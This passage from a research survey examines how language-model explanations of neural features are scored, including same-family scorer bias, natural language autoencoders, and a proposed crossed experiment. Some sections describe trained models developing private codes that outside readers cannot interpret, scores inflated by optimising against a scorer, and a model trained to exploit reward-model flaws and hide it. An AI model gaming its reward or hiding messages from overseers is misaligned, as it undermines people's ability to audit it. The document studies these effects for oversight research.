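Here $T_e$ is the set of texts and $a_t$ is the feature's activation on text $t$. One text that strongly activates the feature can therefore give a poor description a high score. Suppose one in ten sentences written from the description "belt" contains "under her belt". A set of ten would include the expression at least once with probability $1-0.9^{10}\approx 0.65$, and "belt" could then score as well as the correct description. Clarity compares all the texts, so one such sentence affects it less.

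The paper also reports generative accuracy, which measures how reliably texts written from a description activate the feature, and an input score. The input score checks whether texts meant to activate the feature do so more strongly than neutral texts. GPT-5.4 mini carried out the evaluations for every explainer, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which allows a rough comparison between families:

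| Subject model and layer | Generative accuracy, Claude | Generative accuracy, GPT-5 | Input score, Claude | Input score, GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, first layer tested | 40.0 | 38.9 | 71.3 | 77.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B, second layer tested | 49.4 | 49.3 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, first layer tested | 55.7 | 54.5 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, second layer tested | 49.7 | 46.7 | 75.0 | 77.3 |
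| Gemma 2 27B, first layer tested | 44.4 | 35.3 | 73.3 | 72.7 |
| Gemma 2 27B, second layer tested | 18.8 | 18.6 | 42.0 | 46.7 |

Claude's descriptions had higher generative accuracy in all six layers, though four of the differences were smaller than 1.5 points. GPT-5's descriptions had higher input scores in four layers and tied in one. The explainer related to the evaluator had no consistent advantage, but a difference in description quality could hide one, as in the earlier comparisons with a single scorer.

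Generated texts are less useful for finding descriptions that are too narrow. In another example from *SAEExplainer*, the description of a feature is film titles containing the word "Hates". A text full of such titles produced an activation of 12.44, well above the feature's recorded maximum of 2.97. GPT-5 had described the feature as third-person verbs ending in "-s", and a text written from that description produced no activation. The test is good evidence against GPT-5's description, but it does not show that film titles matter. The feature might also be active on "She hates Paris" in an ordinary conversation, but a model asked for film titles would not write that sentence.

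A description that is too broad can also pass if the model writing the texts has the same blind spot as the explainer. Puri and colleagues warn that a language model might not mention the language when it describes a feature for a concept in English, but might mention it when the feature is for the same concept in another language. A related model would probably write all its test texts in English, and they would all activate the feature. The test would then include no German text, for example, which could show that the description was incomplete.

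Using another developer's model to write the texts may help. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions and Gemini 1.5 Pro to write the test sentences. But another developer's model could easily default to English too.

Researchers can also ask the model for counterexamples. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest possible counterexamples and revise its explanations using the real activations, which raised scores. This shows that a model can find some of its own errors, but not how many it misses. The agents in *FIND* tended to begin with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which reveal little about a function that responds to arachnids. When GPT-4 received ten example words, two of them relevant, its success on concept functions rose from 56% to 89% without further experiments.

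These results favour searching ordinary text for activations that the description does not predict, as Huang and colleagues did. The search has to cover a lot of text. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* gives the hypothetical example of a feature active only on mentions of Socrates and Los Angeles, about 0.01% of tokens. A small random sample of text would probably mention neither.

### Effects on the subject model's output

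A description can predict a feature's activity perfectly without explaining the feature's effect on the output. Activity depends on the text the model has read, while the effect depends on how later layers use the feature. Gur-Arieh and colleagues describe a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition. When they amplified it, the model produced more language about war. The feature seems to promote phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war". The description "competitive business language" could get a high simulation score, but it would not predict the effect of amplifying the feature.

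Huang and colleagues tested such effects by copying activations from one run of the model to another. If a neuron represents years, giving it the value it had on "The year after 2000 is" while GPT-2 XL processes "The year after 2023 is" should make the model answer 2001. They used similar tasks involving numbers, verbs, times and places. In each, they changed groups of neurons selected by explanation score, at random, or by how well the neurons' activity matched the relevant words.

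Selecting neurons by explanation score was about as effective as random selection on most tasks. It did better than random for numbers, but much worse than selection by activity. This is partly because individual neurons have little effect. The researchers found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the model's behaviour as predicted, so even an accurate explanation of one neuron could fail the test. But selecting larger groups of neurons by activity did work, so the explanations were a poor guide to which neurons mattered.

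Later work found somewhat larger effects for SAE features. Puri and colleagues measure them with a score called faithfulness:

$$F=\frac{\max(\max_m R_m-R_0,\;0)}{1-R_0}$$

Here $R_m$ is the share of the subject model's outputs that express the described concept when the researchers scale the feature by a factor $m$, and $R_0$ is the share when they set the feature to zero. Average faithfulness was about 0.01 for neurons in Gemma 2 2B and 0.17 for SAE features from the same model. The measure cannot properly detect features that suppress a concept, so some low scores may be misleading.

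Descriptions based on a feature's effects do better on this kind of test. Gur-Arieh and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini describe each feature from either texts that activate it or lists of the tokens that it makes more likely. They then amplified the feature in the subject model and asked GPT-4o-mini to use the description to choose which of three sets of texts resulted. The other two sets came from amplifying unrelated features. For one group of Gemma 2 features, GPT-4o-mini chose correctly 49.2% of the time with descriptions based on activating texts, and 56.5% and 54.9% of the time with two kinds of description based on outputs. Guessing would be right a third of the time. Descriptions based on activating texts usually did better at predicting activity, and combining both kinds of evidence generally gave the best results on both tests.

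GPT-4o-mini both wrote and judged these descriptions, so the output scores could still be inflated if it interprets the descriptions in a way other readers would not. Comparing descriptions with the same judge removes any inflation that is equal for all of them, but not inflation that depends on the kind of description.

Paulo and colleagues' intervention score also depends on a language model's reading of the description. It measures how much more likely the description becomes, according to the scorer, when the scorer sees text produced with the feature amplified:

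$$S=\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid i)\right]-\mathbb{E}\left[\log p(z\mid g)\right]$$

where $z$ is the description, $i$ is text generated with the intervention and $g$ is text generated without it. Paulo and colleagues compare only interventions of equal strength, because a strong enough one could make any feature easy to explain by forcing the model to repeat the same words.

A scorer from the explainer's family might find the description's wording more predictable in general. That would raise both terms by the same amount and leave the score unchanged. But if the two models share an unusual association between a particular phrase and the text produced by the intervention, only the first term will rise, and the score could still be inflated.

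Intervention scores can also identify features that ordinary scores undervalue. One feature in Gemma 2 9B makes the model produce words about reputation, but Paulo and colleagues found no simple description of the texts that activate it, and its detection score was only 0.6. Across the features they tested, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores. The two tests used different descriptions, one based on the feature's effects and the other on the texts that activate it. A feature with a low fuzzing score may therefore be easier to describe by its effects than by the texts that activate it.

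## Explainers trained or selected against their own scorer

In most of the pipelines discussed so far, the score has no effect on the description. Some pipelines use the score to choose among descriptions or to train the explainer. This makes the final description more likely to contain phrases that work unusually well with that scorer, even if no person or other model would understand them.

### Keeping the best of many descriptions

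Suppose a description's score is $q+u$, where $q$ is the score that an unconnected reader would get and $u$ is the part specific to this scorer. If $u$ is zero on average, a description picked at random is no more likely to score too high than too low. That changes when a researcher samples $k$ descriptions and keeps the one with the highest score. If $q$ and $u$ are independent and normally distributed, the expected gain in score is

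$$\underbrace{m_k\,\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_u^2}}}_{\text{gain in } q}\;+\;\underbrace{m_k\,\frac{\sigma_u^2}{\sqrt{\sigma_q^2+\sigma_u^2}}}_{\text{gain in } u}$$

Here $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_u$ are the standard deviations of the two parts, and $m_k$ is the expected maximum of $k$ draws from a standard normal distribution, about 1.97 for $k=25$. With $\sigma_q=0.10$ and $\sigma_u=0.03$, selection improves the description by 0.19 and inflates its score by a further 0.017. If $\sigma_q$ and $\sigma_u$ were equal, half of the gain would be inflation. So most of the gain is real when the candidates differ mainly in quality, but selection can inflate scores even if the scorer's quirks cancel out on average.

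For selection to favor a private phrase, the phrase must also score higher than the clear ones. "Stop commands" scores 1.00 with the related simulator, but "the word stop after a negation" would too, so selecting by score would not favor either. The danger is greater for features that are hard to describe clearly in a sentence, because there may be no clear phrase that scores as well as the private one.

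*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) used this kind of selection to describe all 458,752 neurons in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. GPT-4o-mini wrote many candidate descriptions of each neuron, and a simulator scored them on held-out text. For one neuron, a candidate about technical information or official documentation scored 0.01, while a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB" scored 0.86. Selection seems to have found a pattern here that most readers could use.

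The simulator was a copy of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct that the team had trained to predict activations from GPT-4o-mini's descriptions. They trained a first version on randomly chosen descriptions, used it to select the best descriptions for another 2,000 neurons, and trained a second version on those. They then used the second version to select the best of 50 descriptions for each of 2,000 neurons, and trained GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions like the selected ones. The explainer was therefore trained on descriptions selected by a simulator that had itself been trained on the explainer's descriptions. Choi and colleagues warn that a simulator trained this way could learn patterns that people cannot interpret and give higher scores to descriptions that are harder for people to understand.

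They checked this with a Llama 3.1 70B model that had no training as a simulator. On 100 neurons, the trained simulator gave the automated descriptions an average score of 0.61 and a human expert's descriptions 0.55. The untrained model gave them 0.38 and 0.34. Both averages fell to about 62% of their original values, so the automated descriptions do not seem to have depended more on the trained simulator than the human ones did. However, the expert had also used the trained simulator's scores to improve descriptions, writing about three per neuron. Both simulators were Llama models too, so descriptions that relied on an interpretation common to Llama models could still have scored well.

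The comparison also does not settle whether the trained simulator used its own internal activity to make predictions. The simulator began as a copy of the subject model, so it contained some form of each neuron it had to predict. It might have learned to use that neuron's activity whenever a description was specific enough to identify the neuron. A description could then work as a label for this simulator without telling other readers much about the neuron.

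A description can also be selected because it happens to suit the test texts. Choi and colleagues picked the best of 25 descriptions for each neuron using one set of texts, then scored the winners again on another. Across 100 neurons, the two scores differed by only 0.04 on average, so this effect was small.

### Preference training on real activations

Training can reinforce a scorer's preferences more than a single round of selection does. In *SAEExplainer*, an explainer first learns to imitate Neuronpedia's descriptions and then writes several candidates for each new feature. Each candidate's score is the feature's highest activation on texts written by a second language model, the generator. The highest-scoring candidate becomes the preferred answer. The rejected answer is usually the best of the candidates that score clearly lower, which makes the comparison difficult.

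Direct preference optimization then makes the explainer more likely to write the preferred answer relative to the rejected one. A second round repeats the process with candidates from the improved explainer. For one feature of Llama 3.1 8B, the description changed from "references to naval ships and their specifications" to one about shipbuilding and commissioning, particularly for the Royal Navy. The description's generative accuracy rose from 0 to 1.

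The subject model supplies the reward, so the explainer can't get it just by writing descriptions that a judge rates highly. But the generator still interprets the description, so if the generator happens to write "under her belt", the explainer can learn that "belt" is a good description. Because the score is a maximum, the explainer may also do well by listing many specific strings, any of which might activate the feature. One description names the Dart programming language, a library, a file, a class and two keywords. A text containing nearly all of them produced an activation of 135.54, while the recorded maximum was 80.589. The test cannot show that every item on the list matters, though someone reading the description would reasonably assume so.

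On one layer of Llama 3.1 8B, the first round of preference training raised generative accuracy by 26%, the input score by 20 points and the output score by 5 points. The first two measures are close to what the training rewards. The output score, which tests whether a description predicts the feature's effect on the subject model's output, is more independent of that reward. Its improvement suggests that the explainer learned more than how to prompt the generator, although the gain was smaller, as we would expect for a measure that the training didn't reward.

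### Turning an activation into text and back

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) train the model that writes an explanation and the model that reads it on the same score. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues developed the method at Anthropic and described it in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). An NLA describes the subject model's full activation vector at one token and one layer, rather than a single feature's behaviour across many texts.

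The verbalizer is a copy of the subject model that receives this vector in place of a word in its prompt and writes a description. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer under study. It reads the description and produces a vector of its own. Both train to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}_{h}\,\mathbb{E}_{z\sim V(h)}\,\|h-R(z)\|^2$$

where $h$ is the real activation, $V$ the verbalizer, $z$ its description and $R$ the reconstructor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

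$$\mathrm{FVE}=1-\frac{\mathcal{L}}{\mathbb{E}_h\,\|h-\bar h\|^2}$$

Always predicting the average activation $\bar h$ gives an FVE of 0, and perfect reconstruction gives 1.

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning, which works somewhat like best-of-$k$ selection repeated throughout training. In the versions for open models, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation, and training favours those from which the reconstructor recovers the activation most closely. The reconstructor also adapts to the verbalizer's latest descriptions. The objective does not require the description $z$ to be true or even readable.

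The verbalizer's descriptions are readable because of its starting data. Claude Opus 4.5 read text snippets and described what a language model must be "thinking about" at the point where each one ended. The verbalizer learned to produce these descriptions from activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the descriptions. During the joint training that followed, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from moving far from this starting point. FVE typically rose from about 0.3 to 0.4 before joint training to 0.6 to 0.8 after it, for NLAs of Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. In early experiments without the starting data, some runs degenerated into garbled text while FVE went up, which is direct evidence that a trained pair can score better with text that people cannot read.

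### Anthropic's checks for hidden codes and false claims

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for hidden codes in the finished NLAs by rewriting the descriptions. If the reconstructor relied on unusual word choices or the order of points, paraphrasing the text, shuffling its points or translating it into French should have disrupted the code. These changes lowered FVE only slightly, and the drops did not grow during training. Summarising a description in two or three sentences, or removing its contradictions, lowered FVE substantially. The team expected this because both changes remove information. But two contradictory claims can't both be true, so the drop from removing contradictions suggests that some false claims help the reconstructor.

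The team also edited descriptions and used the reconstructor to turn the edits into changes to the subject model's activations. In a description of an activation from the middle of a rhyming couplet, they changed "rabbit" to "mouse" and edited the related words to match. They added the difference between the two reconstructions to the real activation, and Opus 4.6 then ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house" in about half of the samples. So the meaning of "mouse" to the reconstructor is close enough to the ordinary one to have a predictable effect. This is good evidence against a wholly private language, but it does not show that the original description was true.

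Claude Haiku 4.5 split Opus 4.6's NLA descriptions into individual claims about the input text, checked each one, and found that many were false. Claims about general themes were more often right than claims about details. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while FVE kept rising.

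On average, deleting a true claim harmed reconstruction more than deleting a false one, and deleting a false claim related to the text did more harm than deleting an unrelated one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the reconstructor only a weak check on individual claims. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue that a claim helps reconstruction by pointing close to the right vector, whether or not it is true. On their account, a false claim about the right dynasty helps because it points to nearly the right vector, and true claims help more because they usually point closer. This reading fits the results, including the flat rate of false claims, and would explain why better reconstruction need not make the descriptions more accurate.

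Šekrst and Geld also distinguish identifying an activation from explaining it. Their example is a description of an activation as occurring on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately" and as the model deciding to soften bad news. The reconstructor may need only the list of words to find the right vector, so the claim about softening bad news could be false without lowering the score. The deletion tests cannot settle such cases because they covered only claims about the input text, not claims about the model's reasoning.

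### A pair that began with false statements

Other researchers tested how much the starting data matters. They trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B with Anthropic's released code, using 20,000 documents instead of 100,000. One pair started from Claude's usual descriptions, and another from descriptions that Claude had deliberately made false but that still related to the text. Claude Opus 4.8 then checked the claims each verbalizer made about 1,000 new texts, giving partial credit for partly correct claims.

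| Starting descriptions | FVE before joint training | FVE after | Plausible claims before | Plausible claims after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 0.61 | 0.70 | 21% | 7.6% |
| Deliberately false | 0.33 | 0.68 | 0.08% | 0.7% |

The pair that started from false statements reconstructed almost as well as the pair with the usual start, but 99.3% of its claims were still implausible. The two pairs differed by 0.02 in FVE and by more than tenfold in accuracy. The pair with the usual start also made fewer plausible claims after joint training than before.

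The false descriptions usually still contained some true information. Claude usually quoted the end of the text correctly even when told to make everything false, and the end strongly affects the activation at the last token. A pair whose starting descriptions contained only the paragraph about the ending reached an FVE of 0.67. In a published example, the input breaks off at "exer", partway through a word in a text about strength training. The supposedly implausible description correctly mentions exercise and the unfinished word, though it wrongly adds that the text describes a book. If such correct details are common, a plausibility of 0.7% seems too low, and the judge may have underrated them.

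The false statements could also have worked as a code. One of Claude's false descriptions of a text about Latin American textiles placed their origin in Portuguese fishing villages. If Claude's errors vary systematically with the topic, a reconstructor can learn to recover the topic from them. Giving each verbalizer's descriptions to the other pair's reconstructor would help show whether the reconstructors rely on correct details or on a private code, since only correct details should still be useful after the swap.

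Training did remove some additions that didn't help the reconstructor. In another run, every starting description ended with a statement that Carthage must be destroyed. That sentence disappeared within the first 12% of joint training, probably because it was the same for every activation and used up limited space. Training against a score can therefore remove text that is useless to the reconstructor, but not necessarily text that is false.

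The experiments used one fairly small model and little data. In the researchers' own comparison, Opus 4.6's NLA was much more accurate, though its FVE was only 0.61. Its claims were plausible 64% of the time for themes, 28% for named entities and 24% for details. The figures are not directly comparable because the subject models differ, but they don't support using FVE as a measure of truth.

### Scores that depend on the general topic

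Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, tested the released NLA for Qwen2.5-7B one claim at a time. An open language model changed a single specific claim in a description to a false alternative, and the reconstructor read both versions. If $\tilde r$ measures how similar the reconstruction is to the real activation, with 0 for chance and 1 for a perfect match, the claim's importance is

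$$\Delta\tilde r(c)=\tilde r(z)-\tilde r(z_{\neg c})$$

where $z_{\neg c}$ is the description with claim $c$ changed. Dingeto calls a claim grounded if this drop exceeds a threshold. Grounded does not mean true, only that the reconstruction depends on the claim.

The original descriptions had an average $\tilde r$ of 0.84, but only 2.1% of 1,517 specific claims were grounded at a threshold of 0.05. This share is a lower bound because the test often misses content that is present. In a control, it detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Even if it detected grounded specific claims at that same rate, fewer than 8% of the claims would be grounded.

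Paraphrasing kept 89% of the original $\tilde r$, while hiding the content words left only 4%. The score therefore depended on the general meaning, which agrees with Anthropic's finding of little hidden code. Separately trained linear readers could not recover most of the specific facts from the activation, which suggests that it did not contain them. So the released NLA's main fault seems to be that the verbalizer adds details that are not in the activation and that the reconstructor hardly uses.

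Dingeto used two training methods to reward the verbalizer for making more grounded claims. The reward rose, but a separate audit of individual claims showed no clear improvement. The verbalizer had mostly rearranged its sentences, which changed the units counted in the reward.

### Private codes in synthetic stories

Private codes did appear when Dingeto trained small models on stories with known facts. Each story filled the blanks in a template with a name, a place, an object, an activity and an ending, or with similar facts about a marketplace. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The verbalizer wrote that she was at a market with a mirror, and that she went on to paint and found a shell. The reconstruction was still very close, with a score of 0.94.

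Changing "market", "mirror" or "paint", all false details, lowered the score by 0.10 to 0.14, while changing "Mia", the one true detail, lowered it by only 0.01. The activity came later in the story than the token whose activation the verbalizer received, so "paint" could not have described something the subject model had read and had instead become a signal to the reconstructor.

This happened in all five runs of standard training. To check whether the signals were private, Dingeto replaced the reconstructor with one that had not trained on the verbalizer's descriptions. In the parts of the descriptions that carried codes, the share of grounded claims fell from between 0.53 and 0.89 to between 0.08 and 0.23. The new reconstructor still relied on true claims, so it was not simply worse at the task. The overall score fell by 0.17 to 0.38.

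This is the best evidence that training can inflate scores in this way, because the facts are known and changing the reader isolates the effect of a private code. But the stories had a fixed form and a tiny vocabulary, which probably made codes easier to develop. In the pretrained model Pythia-160M, 48% of a newly trained verbalizer's words were grounded but only 6% were true. That resembles a private code, but false words could also help because they are close in meaning to the right ones.

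Dingeto's solution is to train the subject model to keep chosen facts easy to read from its activations. With this training, the codes disappeared in the synthetic stories, and the share of true words in Pythia-160M rose to 44%, though many false words remained grounded. The method changes the model under study, so it cannot repair descriptions of a model whose weights must stay fixed.

### Knowledge that the verbalizer already had

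A verbalizer is a full language model, so it can add its own knowledge to what it finds in an activation. An activation might contain little more than the topic of a Korean dynasty, and the verbalizer could supply a king's name. According to Dingeto, the 2025 paper *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* found that many tasks used to test such methods can be solved without the subject model's internals. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues say that a language model with the full input text would probably do well on all five of their main tests. Success on those tests can show that a verbalizer improves during training, but it is weak evidence that the method reveals something that could not be learned from the text.

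The same problem affects one of the more impressive results for NLAs. Anthropic trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in reward models, the models that grade responses during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Part of its training data described a fictional Oxford study of those flaws. Auditing agents with an NLA could identify the cause of the behaviour without access to the training data. But the verbalizer began as a copy of this altered model, so its weights already held some knowledge of the fictional study. When the model adds chocolate to a recipe, one of the rewarded quirks, the activation might represent only the chocolate, and the verbalizer might supply the connection to the study.

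Some evidence suggests that the activations mattered. The relevant terms appeared most often at the marker that opens the assistant's turn. NLAs trained on a later layer often mentioned individual quirks but not the reward model, although a verbalizer relying on its own knowledge should have been able to make the connection there too. Starting the verbalizer from the unaltered Haiku 3.5 would be a better control. An auditor who only wants to know what the altered model has learned may not need to separate the activations from the verbalizer's own knowledge, since the knowledge came from that model either way, but any claim about what the model was representing at a particular token depends on separating them.

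### What applies to untrained pairs

When GPT-4 explains and simulates a neuron through prompts alone, the score does not change either copy's weights. The two copies may share tendencies from their earlier training, but they cannot develop a new code as Dingeto's pairs did. The fact that codes developed in all five of those runs therefore does not show how often prompted models share interpretations that other readers would not.

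The result with deliberately false descriptions doesn't transfer directly either. The reconstructor had learned to turn false statements into the right vectors. A prompted simulator has had no such training, so false descriptions still lower its score. This would no longer hold if the simulator learned to compensate for the explainer's mistakes, which Transluce's trained simulator had at least an opportunity to do.

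Šekrst and Geld's argument applies whether or not the explainer was trained against its scorer. A simulator can predict a feature's activity from the information that it is active on "sorry" and "unfortunately", without using the claim that the model is softening bad news. So the simulator's score would not be evidence for that claim, whichever model family the simulator came from.

Selection also affects pipelines that involve no training, whenever researchers choose a prompt, an explainer or a description because it scored well. Dingeto shows that selection alone can remove most of the drop in score caused by a false word. The experiment kept the verbalizer and reconstructor fixed and replaced a true word in descriptions of activations from a version of Pythia-160M. A random false word lowered $\tilde r$ by 0.173 on average, while the false word that scored best from a list of 64 words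 lowered it by only 0.022.

A scorer that took no part in the selection can help detect this. Choi and colleagues compared two prompt formats for the explainer, but noted that their trained simulator had learned from descriptions written with one of them. They repeated the comparison with the untrained simulator, and the same format scored higher.

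## A crossed experiment that would measure the effect

A direct way to measure the same-family advantage is to have every scorer score every explainer's descriptions, using the same features and test texts throughout. Three searches of the preprint archive arXiv found no such study, although one may exist elsewhere. The experiment is therefore a proposal, and the scores that illustrate it are hypothetical.

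Most studies fill only one cell of such a grid. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025), which compares SAEs with a related type of network, uses Llama 3.1 70B both to describe features and to score the descriptions. If Llama interprets its own wording unusually well, this design can't measure the advantage. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* fills two cells, because one model scores descriptions from two explainers. The nearest complete grid is for chat answers. Awuni and colleagues had a judge from each of four model families compare answers from all four.

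### The same-family advantage as a formula

Suppose each of $n$ families provides one model, and each model both explains and scores. Let $S_{ies}$ be the score for feature $i$ when model $e$ writes the description and model $s$ uses it:

$$S_{ies}=\mu+\phi_i+q_e+k_s+\gamma_{es}+\varepsilon_{ies}$$

Here $\mu$ is the overall mean, $\phi_i$ is how easy the feature is, and $q_e$ and $k_s$ are again the explainer's quality and the scorer's skill. The interaction $\gamma_{es}$ is whatever this explainer and this scorer gain or lose as a pair, and $\varepsilon_{ies}$ is noise. A family bonus would appear in the interaction terms of matched pairs. The same-family advantage is

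$$\Delta=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{e}\bar S_{e,e}-\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{e\neq s}\bar S_{e,s}$$

where each $\bar S$ is an average over features. Every explainer has the same weight in both halves of the formula, and so does every scorer, so $q_e$ and $k_s$ cancel. The feature term cancels because all pairs work on the same features.

Awuni and colleagues use almost the same model, but each of their comparisons divides one point between two answers, so every judge's scores average 0.5. This removes the judge's general effect and lets them isolate the interaction by comparing different judges' scores for the same family's answers. But explanation scores have no fixed average, because a skilled scorer can do better with every description. Comparing scorers on one family's descriptions would therefore not isolate the interaction.

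### An example with two families

Suppose families A and B produce these average scores:

| | A scores | B scores |
|---|---|---|
| A explains | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| B explains | 0.56 | 0.57 |

The matched pairs average 0.595 and the mismatched pairs 0.555, so the same-family advantage is 0.04.

A researcher who tested only A's descriptions would compare 0.62 with 0.55 and report an advantage of 0.07, while one who tested only B's would compare 0.57 with 0.56 and report 0.01. If both families have the same bonus, the two results differ because A is a better scorer than B by 0.03, which raises the first and lowers the second. Fixing the scorer instead gives an advantage of 0.06 with A and 0.02 with B, and these differ because A also writes slightly better descriptions.

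The same four scores would also fit a bonus of 0.08 for A and none for B, if B were slightly better than A in both roles. An experiment with two families can measure only the average bonus, which is 0.04 in either case. Adding a third family would distinguish the two possibilities, because it would show how well A and B explain and score when paired with a model related to neither.

Human ratings can also help separate a model's bias toward its own answers from the quality of those answers. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) predicts a language model's rating of an answer from the average rating by three people. Its regression has separate terms for the judge's own answers and for answers by other models in its family. Among the nine judges tested, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overrated their own answers, while Llama 3 8B underrated its own. If explanation scores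 varied like this, an average advantage near zero could hide a large bonus in one family and a penalty in another.

### How many features it needs

With two families, the contrast for feature $i$ is

$$d_i=\tfrac12\left(S_{i,A,A}+S_{i,B,B}-S_{i,A,B}-S_{i,B,A}\right)$$

and its average over features is $\Delta$. Assume that $d_i$ has a standard deviation $\sigma$ of 0.20. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.04, with a two-sided test at the 5% level, the experiment needs

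$$N=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\Delta^2}=\frac{7.84\times0.20^2}{0.04^2}=196$$

features. An advantage of 0.02 would take four times as many, or 784.

The result depends heavily on the assumed standard deviation of 0.20. In the explainer comparison in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, simulation scores for Pythia features had standard deviations of 0.187 and 0.174. If the four scores for a feature had standard deviations of about 0.18 and were uncorrelated, $d_i$ would too have a standard deviation of about 0.18. It would be smaller if some features were easy for all four pairs, as we expect. But the paper's scores had standard deviations of 0.21 to 0.35 with randomly drawn examples. A pilot with 50 features would estimate $\sigma$ with a standard error of about 10%, which is precise enough to set the final number of features.

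More families make each feature more informative. If the noise is independent between cells, the variance of the contrast is proportional to $1/(n-1)$, where $n$ is the number of families. With four families, the experiment would need about 66 features to detect an advantage of 0.04, compared with 196 for two families. The number of scores would rise by only about 35%, from 784 to 1,056.

They also make the result less dependent on one unusual model. When Awuni and colleagues removed Qwen as a judge, the overall advantage fell from 6.7 percentage points to 3.7, while removing any other judge raised it to between 7.1 and 9.1. Adding features or prompts cannot reduce this uncertainty, because it comes from the choice of families.

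### Why the examples need several draws

Using the same texts in all four cells removes the overall effect of easy or difficult texts on scores, but the advantage still depends on which texts are used. For example, the related scorer's lead with "stop commands" appears only if the test contains plain "stop".

A single draw of texts can therefore produce a false result that looks precise. With 196 features and a standard deviation of 0.20, the standard error is about 0.014. Suppose the advantage also varies between draws with a standard deviation of 0.02, shifting all features together. The usual calculation leaves out this variation, so when there is no true advantage, the experiment would still produce a significant one about 25% of the time instead of 5%. Adding features would raise that rate, because the calculated standard error would shrink while the variation between draws stayed the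 same.

Five draws would reduce the draws' contribution to the standard error to about 0.009 and let researchers estimate that contribution. Each draw should include new examples for the explainers, new descriptions and separate test texts. Choosing the texts independently for each feature would also help, because a sampling accident would then be less likely to affect every feature in the same direction.

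### Why the models should have similar ability

The formula removes differences in ability only if description quality and scorer skill add together. They may multiply instead, because a skilled scorer can get more out of a good description. Suppose the score is quality times skill, with both equal to 0.9 for A and 0.7 for B. The matched pairs score 0.81 and 0.49, for an average of 0.65. Both mismatched pairs score 0.63. The formula would then give an advantage of 0.02 even though there is no family bonus.

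Under this assumption, the false advantage is half the product of the models' difference in explanation quality and their difference in scoring skill. It is positive whenever the better explainer is also the better scorer, which is likely. It disappears if the models are equal in either role, so researchers need two models with similar ability in only one role. They should judge that ability from mismatched pairs, or from pairings with a third model family, because scores from matched pairs already include any bonus.

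Using a large and a small model from each family would help to check this. Awuni and colleagues did so, and found an advantage of 4.6 points with small judges and 6.7 with large ones. They also excluded a fifth model, Falcon 40B, under criteria set before they calculated the advantage. Ties made up 88.5% of Falcon's judgements, compared with an average of 3.4% for the other judges. A crossed experiment on explanations needs similar exclusion rules, because a scorer that gives nearly the same prediction for every text would add noise but no information about families.

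### Controls that help explain an advantage

A positive $\Delta$ would show that matched pairs do better, but not why. Every cell should also include the shuffled explanations and explanation-free rules from *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, and a run in which the scorer gets no explanation. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) tests explanations in text classification, and its average scores for Qwen, Phi and Gemma were mostly about 0.64 to 0.68, with or without explanations. Finding no family advantage in a test like that would be weak evidence that none exists, because the simulators hardly need the explanations.

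Next, a model from outside the families under test should paraphrase every description without seeing the feature's examples. Suppose the related scorer gets 1.00 from the original description, "stop commands", and the outside scorer gets 0.67. If the paraphrase is "commands that contain the word stop", both should get 0.67, and the advantage disappears because the related scorer's score falls. If the paraphrase is "orders not to stop", both should get 1.00, and the advantage disappears because the outside scorer's score rises. Either result suggests that the related scorer understood the original wording in a way the outside scorer did not, but the second also shows that the outside paraphraser could work out what it meant.

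Human readers can reveal interpretations that all the language models share. Bouchacourt and Brison had five medical experts read feature descriptions and predict whether each feature would be active on a passage. Their average predictions correlated with real activity at 0.81 and were right for 27 of 30 passages. The features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores, so the result is little evidence about typical descriptions. It does suggest that people can do the task and that high-scoring descriptions can be clear to them.

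People may also score lower than models because they are tired or less familiar with the subject. To separate these causes from unclear wording, the experiment could treat people as another family and have them write descriptions as well as read them. The formula for $\Delta$ then compares scores when people and models each read descriptions written by their own kind with scores when they read each other's. An advantage for own-kind descriptions could come from phrasing that language models in general understand better than people do.

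TF-IDF word lists can serve as an unrelated explainer. In Bouchacourt and Brison's study, MedGemma wrote descriptions and predicted activity from them. Across 18 comparisons, its correlations when predicting from its own descriptions ranged from 0.009 lower to 0.048 higher than when predicting from the word lists. If its descriptions were at least as informative as the lists, any bonus from using the same model for both tasks was no larger than these differences, so planning only for an advantage of 0.04 may be optimistic.

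Researchers can also compare the scorers' predictions directly. Bouchacourt and Brison had Qwen2.5 3B and Gemma 3 4B score the same items as MedGemma. The average correlations between two models' predictions were 0.49 to 0.83 when the models used MedGemma's descriptions and 0.17 to 0.56 when they saw raw examples instead. In the crossed experiment, a description would be a good candidate for private wording if related scorers agreed closely when using it and unrelated scorers agreed little.

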